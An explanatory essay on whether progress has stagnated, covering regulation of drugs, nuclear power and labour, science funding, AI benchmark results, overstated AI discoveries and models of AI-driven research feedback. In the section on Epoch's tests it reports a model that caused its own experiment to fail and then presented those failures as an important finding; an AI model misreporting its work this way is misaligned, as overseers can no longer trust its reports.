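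Critics replied that the number of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted. FDA officials argued that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones. A government review of medicines approved between 1938 and 1962 also gives reason to doubt Peltzman's assumption that doctors and patients were already good at weeding out drugs that didn't work. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

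Britain is a useful comparison because it didn't require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American effectiveness requirement caused the whole difference, the requirement halved research productivity, and other causes cut it by two thirds. Britain had introduced its own safety reviews by then, so regulation's total effect could be larger. Still, a halving is small compared with the hundredfold decline described by Eroom's law.

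The FDA was too slow for a time. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and review times fell by roughly half. Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had given patients 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs the FDA later withdrew as unsafe. But the number of drugs per research dollar kept falling until about 2010, because most of the time and money goes into finding and testing a drug before the FDA reviews it.

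Thiel would go much further. He wants to drop the requirement for double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, and let people take anything that is safe. But more than half of the drugs that pass the first safety trials fail at the next stage, often because they don't work. Without controlled trials, doctors would have trouble telling which drugs work. Thiel also suspects that the FDA resists drugs with a mass market because approving too many of them would bankrupt the country. The agency's approval of GLP-1 drugs for obesity, which affects about 100 million Americans, is evidence against this.

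### Firms and industries

Case studies of nuclear power and medicine may exaggerate the effect of regulation, because people study the industries where it is heaviest. A French labour law allows a broader test. Once a company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and form a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen compared companies on either side of this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023).

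The share of companies innovating dropped sharply just below 50 employees. To check whether the rules were responsible, Aghion and his co-authors looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports rose. Most companies responded by patenting more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past it. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

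A tenth of a point a year is a large effect for one set of labour rules. To produce Gordon's 0.8-point slowdown, though, the United States would have had to adopt the equivalent of eight such sets in the early 1970s. Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules reduced only incremental patents. A company that will cross the threshold anyway has reason to try for an invention big enough to carry it well past. On this evidence, labour rules don't discourage the breakthroughs that Thiel and Hall miss most, although a law that stops a product from going on sale might.

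In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) examined whether regulation explained why fewer people were starting businesses. New establishments fell from 13.7% of the total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. They measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules, and used software to match each rule to the industries it affected. Across 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, they found no significant link between growth in regulation and the rate at which businesses opened, created jobs or cut them. Tabarrok has long argued that the FDA is too strict, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

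*Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, objects that the index gives a rule about hanging up a poster the same weight as one that costs power stations billions. The objection is fair, and the statistical result is also less conclusive than it sounds. In the study, a doubling of regulation was associated with 0.5 percentage points more new establishments, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point fewer to almost 2 points more. Since the total decline was 2 points, regulation could have caused a substantial part of it without showing up in the result. The data also exclude state and local rules and begin long after the 1970s.

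Construction, where local rules matter most, fits the regulation argument well. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Other economists have linked the decline to land-use rules, which keep building firms small by making large projects hard to approve. But construction is only about 4% of the economy. If productivity there had grown by 2% a year instead of falling, national growth would have been a little over 0.1 percentage points higher, not counting any benefit from people moving to better-paid cities.

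Opponents of regulation sometimes cite a far larger estimate. John Dawson and John Seater calculated in 2013 that the growth of federal rules since 1949 had slowed the American economy by 2 percentage points a year. By that estimate, the economy could have been more than three times as large by 2011 if the rules hadn't grown. They measured regulation by the number of pages in the federal rulebook. Many other things also changed steadily after 1949, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of regulation with data from one country.

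### Caution in science

Thiel thinks scientists became timid as well. He says that an official at the Pentagon's research agency in the 1960s could give money to twenty brilliant people he knew, but that formal applications and peer review then replaced this personal judgement, and eccentric scientists lost out. He also says that only about 2% of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research, go to scientists under 40. That figure is probably too low, but young scientists' share has fallen. Scientists aged 36 or younger held 18% of the NIH's main research grants in 1983 and 3% in 2010.

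The best-known evidence that funding rules matter is a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, which compared two groups of leading American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, had chosen the 73 biologists in the first group for at least five years of support, and it let them change direction and gave them time to recover from failure. Those in the second group had won prestigious awards early in their careers but relied on NIH grants, which were typically shorter and tied to a particular project.

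The Hughes scientists produced 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% than would be expected from the comparison group. They also produced 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Both increases would be expected if the scientists were taking bigger risks. But the institute didn't choose scientists at random, and it may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. It also gave them plenty of money, so the study can't show that patience alone made the difference.

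Later evidence is mixed. Kevin Boudreau and his colleagues randomly assigned 142 experts to judge research proposals and found that they gave lower scores to the more novel ones. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya reported in 2020 that the NIH had become less likely to fund work that builds on very recent ideas. But Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that NIH projects with better review scores produced more highly cited papers and more patents, so reviewers do recognise good work. Kyle Myers and several co-authors asked American academics how they would use hypothetical grants, and found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and only slightly.

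Longer and more forgiving grants seem likely to help some scientists, but cautious grant committees are an unlikely cause of the slowdown after 1970. Companies pay for about three quarters of American research and development today, and they don't need approval from an NIH grant committee to do it.

### What the rules bought

A power station that installs equipment to clean its smoke uses more capital and labour to produce the same electricity. Statisticians record this as a fall in productivity, because they don't count cleaner air as part of the station's output. Some of the measured slowdown therefore reflects a choice to spend money on health instead of more goods.

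Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, estimated at the time that by 1975, pollution and workplace-safety rules introduced since 1967 had lowered productivity in American business by 1.4%. That is just under 0.2 percentage points a year, or about a fifth of the 0.8-point slowdown. It is the most relevant estimate for the 1970s, though it leaves out inventions that companies abandoned because of the rules.

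The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2011 that the 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act would prevent 230,000 early deaths in 2020, and that their benefits that year would be about 30 times their cost. The agency was judging its own work, and most of the estimated benefit depends on the dollar value it assigned to preventing early deaths. But even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

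The United States also removed important rules at the end of the 1970s, when it stopped controlling airline routes and fares and let railways and lorry firms set most of their own prices. Freight railways became far more productive, which supports the claim that bad rules can hold an industry back. But national productivity growth stayed slow until 1996.

Productivity growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan, although their rules were different. Thiel told Ross Douthat that the rest of the world defers to the FDA and the NRC, so American caution spreads. This claim is plausible for medicines, because companies want to sell in the world's largest drug market. It is wrong for nuclear power, since France, South Korea and China kept building reactors after the United States had nearly stopped.

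### Fear of catastrophe

Thiel believes the rules stem from a deeper fear of technology that began with the atomic bomb. He explains the 25-year gap between Hiroshima and the slowdown by saying that cultural change starts in childhood. He thinks children who grew up on Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin were less eager to go to the moon. A theory with such a flexible delay is hard to test. Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack, had one of the world's fastest-growing economies for the next 25 years and built more than 50 reactors. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* also disputes his comparisons with ancient Rome and Ming China, arguing that Rome collapsed because of money troubles, disease and political division, not a lack of inventiveness.

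Thiel also gives the argument a religious form. He told The Harvard Salient that the slogan of the Antichrist is "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters. He means that a movement promising to protect everyone from nuclear war, climate change or AI could win enough power to control technology everywhere, and would then stop it from advancing. He accepts that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and that some environmental worries are justified. But he thinks stagnation is also dangerous, because people in an economy that doesn't grow can get ahead only by taking from each other.

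Some risks justify caution even if Thiel is right about the harm stagnation does. He provisionally guessed that AI might add 1% a year to GDP for ten to fifteen years. If the boost lasted ten years, starting it a year late would leave output about 1% lower in each of those years, for a total loss of a tenth of one year's output. A disaster that halved output for twenty years would mean losing ten years' output, 100 times as much. On these numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than one percentage point.

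The arithmetic gives a different answer if AI's benefits are much larger than Thiel guessed, or if a delay wouldn't make anyone safer. It also leaves out his main worry, that whoever enforces a worldwide delay may keep that power.

It also matters whether people can learn from a mistake. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by investigating crashes, and a regulator who allowed no crashes would have had to ban flying. Learning from accidents doesn't work when the first one could be irreversible.

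Biologists paused certain experiments in 1974 because some of them feared that splicing genes into bacteria might create a dangerous new microbe. They agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and went back to work. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

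## Has progress in AI been overstated?

Sceptics have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Enthusiasts have more often been wrong about how soon those abilities would change people's jobs. Some widely reported discoveries also turned out to be false or less impressive than they seemed. People who call AI overhyped may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that its abilities aren't real, that high test scores don't reflect useful work, that particular discoveries didn't happen as reported, or that predictions about its effects were wrong.

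### Earlier claims of a plateau

In his 2014 paper, Gordon argued that "big data", the huge customer records that companies were collecting, would do little for growth. Firms mostly used it for marketing, which he considered zero-sum. One airline could study its frequent flyers to win passengers from another, and the other would then do the same. He was right about productivity, which grew slowly for most of the next decade. But he judged data by how companies were using it at the time. Researchers were already training neural networks on large collections of images and text, and that work led to today's AI models.

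In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, is the method behind nearly all recent AI. Marcus argued that making networks bigger would not make them truthful or able to reason reliably, and he recommended combining them with older, rule-based software. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much more capable GPT-4 the following March. His doubts about truthfulness have held up better than his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, since chatbots still invent facts. His recommendation has also held up better, because today's models write and run ordinary programs and can check their mathematics with rule-based software. But neural networks still generate the ideas, and they have kept improving.

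In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger training runs were producing smaller gains. According to The Information, OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, an expensive model with modest gains, and within two months announced that it would stop offering it to software developers. So the reports were accurate about larger training runs.

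By then, AI companies had found another way to improve their models. They gave the models problems with known answers, let them reason at length and rewarded them for answering correctly. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model trained this way, had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored no more than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public, and it scored about 10%. The announcement therefore exaggerated what users would get, but the released model still scored about five times the old record.

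Another wave of disappointment followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The New Yorker published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport titled *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* People were disappointed partly because OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, and GPT-5 was only a small step up from the most recent one. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person a little over two hours. The figure for GPT-4 was about five minutes. The improvement was in line with the earlier trend, and models have improved greatly since.

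The pessimists of 2024 and 2025 were right about particular methods or products but wrong to conclude that AI as a whole was slowing down. Their record is a reason to doubt the next claim of a plateau. Further progress still isn't guaranteed, because AI companies needed a new method in 2024 and might fail to find one the next time they need one.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI's abilities are real, because a computer can check a proof line by line. AI has also advanced fastest in mathematics. In mid-2024 AI models still had trouble with high-school mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems designed for top human experts.

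Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that are very hard to guess. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the newsletter Latent Space reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

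Answers to unsolved mathematics problems can't have leaked into an AI's training data, because nobody had found them. A doubter could question results on FrontierMath, since OpenAI paid for much of that benchmark and has seen many of its problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That pace is 16 times the previous record of four in a year. The ranking measures fame more than importance, but mathematicians have usually tried hard to solve famous problems.

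djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a conjecture. Some people suspect this because a computer can try many possibilities. But among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The most famous of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code that a computer can check step by step. Two organisations that maintain the checking software and its library of mathematics endorsed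 it the next day.

Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans. So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but still have to work out why. AI also did not find the proof alone. Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

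AI needed less help to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to show that other problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* on/off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better methods had reduced that multiplier to about 1.3, but under the hypothesis it could never fall below some fixed number greater than 1. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method whose average multiplier per switch approaches 1 as the puzzle grows.

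The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Human understanding followed much faster than it has for the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The discovery may not make today's software faster, because the algorithm's advantage may appear only in enormous problems.

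Some of these solutions were also cheap to find. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI statement that the computing needed to solve the ten problems would cost customers roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem. That excludes the far larger cost of developing the model. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, these solutions show that AI does more than repeat what people have written.

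### Do high scores reflect useful work?

Sceptics get their best current evidence from Epoch, which also measured the progress in mathematics. In October 2026 it gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment planning. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

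*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well AI models did tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch scored the results with the rubric it would use for a human employee, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

The next round, in November, included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for Epoch's staff on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The two leading models were 17 points apart in this round but roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so those benchmarks evidently miss something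 that matters in Epoch's work.

The models' mistakes suggest what that might be. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, when a careful junior researcher would have suspected the setup. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced one too crowded to read easily. In November the models still tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important result.

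Epoch's test covers only a few tasks at one small organisation, and most employees get feedback before anyone judges their final draft. An AI that scores 82% may save its user a lot of time even if it can't replace her. The score can also overstate how close the AI is to doing the whole job, because the last 18% may contain the hardest parts.

Other tests of paid work have had similar results. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. The best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8%. Some of that rise came from better software around the models. The table compares these results with two tests that need no human judge.

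| Test | Earlier best result | Latest result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4: research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Computer |
| Slay the Spire: a strategy video game, at base difficulty | Models struggled to win (spring 2026) | 98% of games won (October 2026) | Computer |
| Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects | 2.5% (2025) | 15.8% (2026) | People |
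| Epoch's own work: share of the rubric met | 65% (October 2026) | 82%, with no task fully passed (November 2026) | People |

Scores on some newer tests are even lower. The College Fix reports that every AI agent scored zero on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on a collection of tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. These scores show what AI can't yet do, but they are a poor guide to how long that will last, because benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current models fail. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, started at 5%.

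### Why checkable tasks run ahead

A task is easier for AI to learn when a computer can check the answer. During training, the model attempts a problem many times, software marks each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A company can repeat this millions of times without paying anyone to mark the work. Nobody has comparable software for judging whether a research question is good or a chart is clear.

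Automatic checking also helps after training. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one of every 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

*1 − 0.999^5,000 = 0.993*

If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out. If the model were writing research reports, someone would have to read 5,000 drafts to find the five good ones. An AI judge might choose badly, because Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Training a model against such a judge could make it worse.

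Public successes in mathematics are also judged by a different standard from an employee's work. A model that tries 1,000 open problems and solves 30 has made history, but an accountant who got 3% of her accounts right would lose her job. AI can therefore be superhuman at finding new proofs and still fail at ordinary office work, where every result has to meet the standard.

However, easily checked results aren't enough for AI to do well at a task. Wins in the game Slay the Spire are easy to verify, yet the best models win only about 20% of games at the hardest difficulty, whereas top human players win an estimated 85%. Each game requires a long series of decisions, and an early mistake can ruin it. The original game is nearly ten years old and models have been trained on a lot of material about it, so Epoch also tested the 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra hadn't simply memorised a strategy for the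 old game, as it won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Top players win about 95% at that setting.

Hong and colleagues give two more reasons benchmarks can make AI look more useful than it is. Developers sometimes train models for a particular test, much as schools teach to the test, and many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Benchmarks can also be badly made. When Epoch reviewed eight of them in October, it verified one, called three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

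### The developers who felt faster

A 2025 trial by METR remains the best evidence that users' impressions of AI can be unreliable. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and collected 246 tasks they needed to do anyway. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models.

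The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and they spent time reading and correcting its suggestions.

A simple example shows how a tool that often works can still waste time. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand, and requesting and checking an AI draft takes one hour. If a draft is unusable, the programmer throws it away and does the whole task herself. The average time is then

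*1 hour + (share of drafts that are unusable × 4 hours)*

Gradual improvement in AI can produce a sudden change in its usefulness. If a worker needs four hours to do a task herself and one hour to check an AI draft, and has to do the task herself whenever the draft is unusable, then AI slows her down when only 10% of drafts are usable, because the task takes 4.6 hours on average. She breaks even at 25%, and at 80% the average falls to 1.8 hours. A model can therefore improve for years without saving her any time, then become very useful within a few months.

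METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. So the 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence about current models. But the gap between what programmers believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

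Test scores are good evidence of how well AI does tasks that resemble the test, but they exaggerate how much of a whole job it can do alone. The gap between scores and job performance is shrinking for some kinds of work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates such chart-making in its daily work.

### Discoveries that were not as reported

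The most serious failure was a study of AI's effect on research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on more than 1,000 scientists at a large company's materials laboratory. With an AI tool, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

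In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. One of the few apparently precise estimates of how much AI speeds up industrial research was therefore worthless, and anyone who had used it in a forecast needed to start again. This doesn't show that AI is useless to materials scientists.

In 2023 materials scientists in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, using AI to plan and interpret the work. A group led by the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Many of the 41 were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified. An expert was still needed to identify the products, although the robots could mix and heat powders without help.

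At least one claim about AI's progress in mathematics was overstated. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that he had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers, which is useful but isn't the same as producing new proofs. Human contributors had been finding old answers too. Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of those had been solved years before.

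OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had retracted three and revised 14 more within a day. Those 17 papers are only 2.4% of the total, but more errors may remain, since nobody can read 722 papers in a day. Grossman recalls a mathematician who guessed that only 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. Computer-checked proofs are especially valuable in fields where so few people can read the papers.

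Claims about AI progress in biology are harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team there had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

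Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Both teams could have found the same system independently, since such databases are open to anyone. The dispute is about who found the system first and how much the AI did alone, and outsiders can't settle either point without records of the search. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so comparing their importance to CRISPR's was premature.

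An announcement of AI progress is more trustworthy when outsiders can check it. A computer-checked proof is reliable no matter who publishes it. Claims that AI worked without human guidance or made a laboratory more productive deserve more doubt, because the people making them usually control the evidence.

### Were the predictions right?

The table lists some well-known forecasts about what AI would be able to do and how it would affect work.

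| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Professional forecasters, 2021: the best model will score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by mid-2022 | It scored 50% | Too pessimistic |
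| Paul Christiano, AI researcher, 2022: 8% chance that AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Two companies' models did so in July 2025 | Probably too pessimistic |
| Terence Tao, mathematician, 2024: the hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for at least several years | GPT-6 Astra nearly completed an even harder tier in under two years | Too pessimistic |
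| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output | Programmers took up coding agents, but national productivity grew more slowly than in 2024 | Mostly too optimistic |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | In October he said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies, but nobody showed it for the whole industry | Too optimistic about the industry |

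The forecasts were too pessimistic about mathematics tests and too optimistic about jobs and companies. These six aren't a random sample, and Christiano's may have been reasonable even though the event he considered unlikely happened. But we would expect this pattern if AI learns fastest on tasks whose results can be checked. Hinton's forecast also failed because, although AI became good at spotting many diseases on scans, radiologists also speak to other doctors, handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility for the result.

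Some forecasters wrongly assumed that AI would transform the economy as soon as it did well on tests, much as some carmakers promised driverless taxis after a few good demonstrations. Organisations take time to change, and AI's measured effect on national productivity is still small. But some pessimists have wrongly treated slow economic effects as evidence that the technology itself had stalled.

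Forecasts about AI doing whole jobs may soon become easier to judge. Epoch AI describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get AI to do his job early in 2026. He chose tasks he did regularly and tested how well AI could do them. AI failed at every task, but he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

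## Can AI speed up research if ideas get harder to find?

AI can speed up research even as ideas get harder to find, if it adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows. It already seems to be speeding up AI research. Nobody knows whether that speed-up could sustain itself, with each generation of AI doing the research that produces a better one. Sciences that depend on laboratory experiments will probably gain less.

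### The research equation

Most of the debate uses an equation that the Stanford economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

*growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)*

A is the level of technology and S is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.75, it multiplies the rate by only 1.68 (2^0.75). The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate produced by the same research effort to an eighth (2^−3).

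With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving but ever more slowly. If it grows by 1.25% a year today and β is 3, the growth rate halves in about 27 years and halves again over the following 53. For growth to hold steady, research effort has to keep rising:

*lasting growth rate = λ × growth rate of research effort / β*

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) follows Bloom's team in using a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives lasting growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4 / 2.4).

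In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones worked out what happens if the population shrinks. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only 100 years' work at today's level. With λ at 1, β at 3 and technology growth starting at 1.25% a year, that is enough to raise technology by about two thirds, which would take some 40 years at the current growth rate. Growth falls towards zero, and living standards level off while the population keeps shrinking.

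Jones's result is the bleakest version of the stagnation thesis, because small families are enough to cause stagnation even if policy is good and people remain willing to take risks. It also assumes that people, rather than AI, do the research.

### Research feedback

Suppose AI can do everything a researcher does. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes:

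*growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)*

If λ/β exceeds 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. For example, if λ is 1, β is 0.5 and efficiency first doubles in 12 months, the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. If β is 1.5 instead, AI still improves but the feedback weakens, so the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24.

When a technology helps researchers improve it, the feedback usually fades very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including some who worked on photocopiers at Xerox. Better photocopiers therefore sped up photocopier research, but too little for anyone to notice. AI could be different because it might do most of the research instead of a small part of it.

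The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that in this model AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. The model may therefore understate the feedback's potential effect.

### One dataset, opposite forecasts

Bloom's team estimated that β is 3.1 for the American economy and about 0.2 for computer chips. Chip density rose about three-million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold, which roughly matches the chip estimate because three million to the power of 0.2 is about 20. The table assumes that λ is 1.

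| Technology | β | λ/β | Extra research needed at each doubling to keep growth steady | Growth after one doubling, if research effort also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (TFP) | 3.1 | 0.3 | 8.6 times as much | Falls to 23% of its earlier rate |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 15% more | Rises to 174% of its earlier rate |

People can therefore cite the same paper to forecast that AI progress will accelerate rapidly, if they expect AI research to behave like chip research, or that it will fizzle out, if they expect it to behave like the whole economy.

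The figures differ so much partly because doubling TFP is a much bigger achievement than doubling chip density. Chip density doubled every two years, while TFP growing at 1.25% a year takes 55 years to double, so doubling TFP a second time takes far more extra research than doubling chip density again.

The optimistic forecast also assumes that research effort doubles whenever the technology does, which the chip data don't support. In the chip industry, effort grew by only about 15% per doubling, mostly because firms hired more people. If a doubling of computing power led to only 10% more useful research, feedback would fade even with β at 0.2. The pessimistic forecast has a similar weakness, because it assumes AI software is as hard to improve as US economic output as a whole.

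### Estimates for AI software

Measuring the ratio for AI software directly would be better, but the evidence is thin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, looked at estimates for software in general and concluded that an explosion was plausible but the evidence was inconclusive.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, as recent trends suggest, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and AI would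 then be advancing more than ten times as fast as today.

That is better treated as a scenario than a forecast. It applies only once AI does all the research, and for two of the three areas, the 90% range for λ/β also includes values well below 1. Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers who had published papers, which misses much of the work inside companies. Software also improved while computing power was growing extremely fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains credited to better ideas may have depended on bigger computers, in which case the true ratio is lower.

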